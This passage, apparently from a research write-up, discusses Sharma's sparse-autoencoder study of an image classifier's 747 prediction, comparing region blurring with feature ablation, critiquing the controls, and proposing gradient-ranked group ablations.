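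| Blur a random area of 3 by 3 patches | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Remove the feature at its most active position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Remove the feature at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |

The regions clearly mattered much more than the features. Blurring the larger region had about 46 times the effect of removing a feature everywhere. Removing the wing-and-engine feature had the largest effect of the eight, but it lowered the logit by only 0.237 and changed no prediction. Without the ablation, someone could have concluded from the pictures and the blurring results that the network recognises a 747 by that feature.

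The comparison is uneven because blurring a region affects every feature there, while the ablation removes only one. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over many features, and the autoencoder's placement after the last stage supports this. From there, the network only averages the 49 positions, normalises the result and applies a linear layer. No later layers could compensate for the missing feature, so a small drop means the feature's own contribution is small. The averaging also explains why removing a feature at one position has so little effect.

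The controls are weaker than they look. A random area may show sky, so the larger effect of blurring the chosen area may only mean that the aircraft matters more than the sky. Blurring another part of the aircraft would be a fairer control. Sharma also found that removing random features had almost no effect, but a random feature in a sparse code is usually inactive. Removing another equally active feature would be more informative.

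The blurring results also show a risk in the final step, which maps the feature back to pixels. Blurring the patch where a feature was most active lowered its activation by 0.310, while blurring the surrounding 3 by 3 patches lowered it by 1.578. Enlarging the feature's activation grid and laying it over the photograph would therefore miss much of the area that drives the feature.

Sharma recommends that future work remove groups of related features. In this network, it would be better to group features by their estimated effect than by appearance. The calculation after the last stage is nearly linear, so gradients should estimate the contributions of all 8,192 features well. An investigator could rank the features for one photograph with a single backward pass, then remove the top group together to check its estimated total contribution. Altering parts of the image could then show what activates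 the group.
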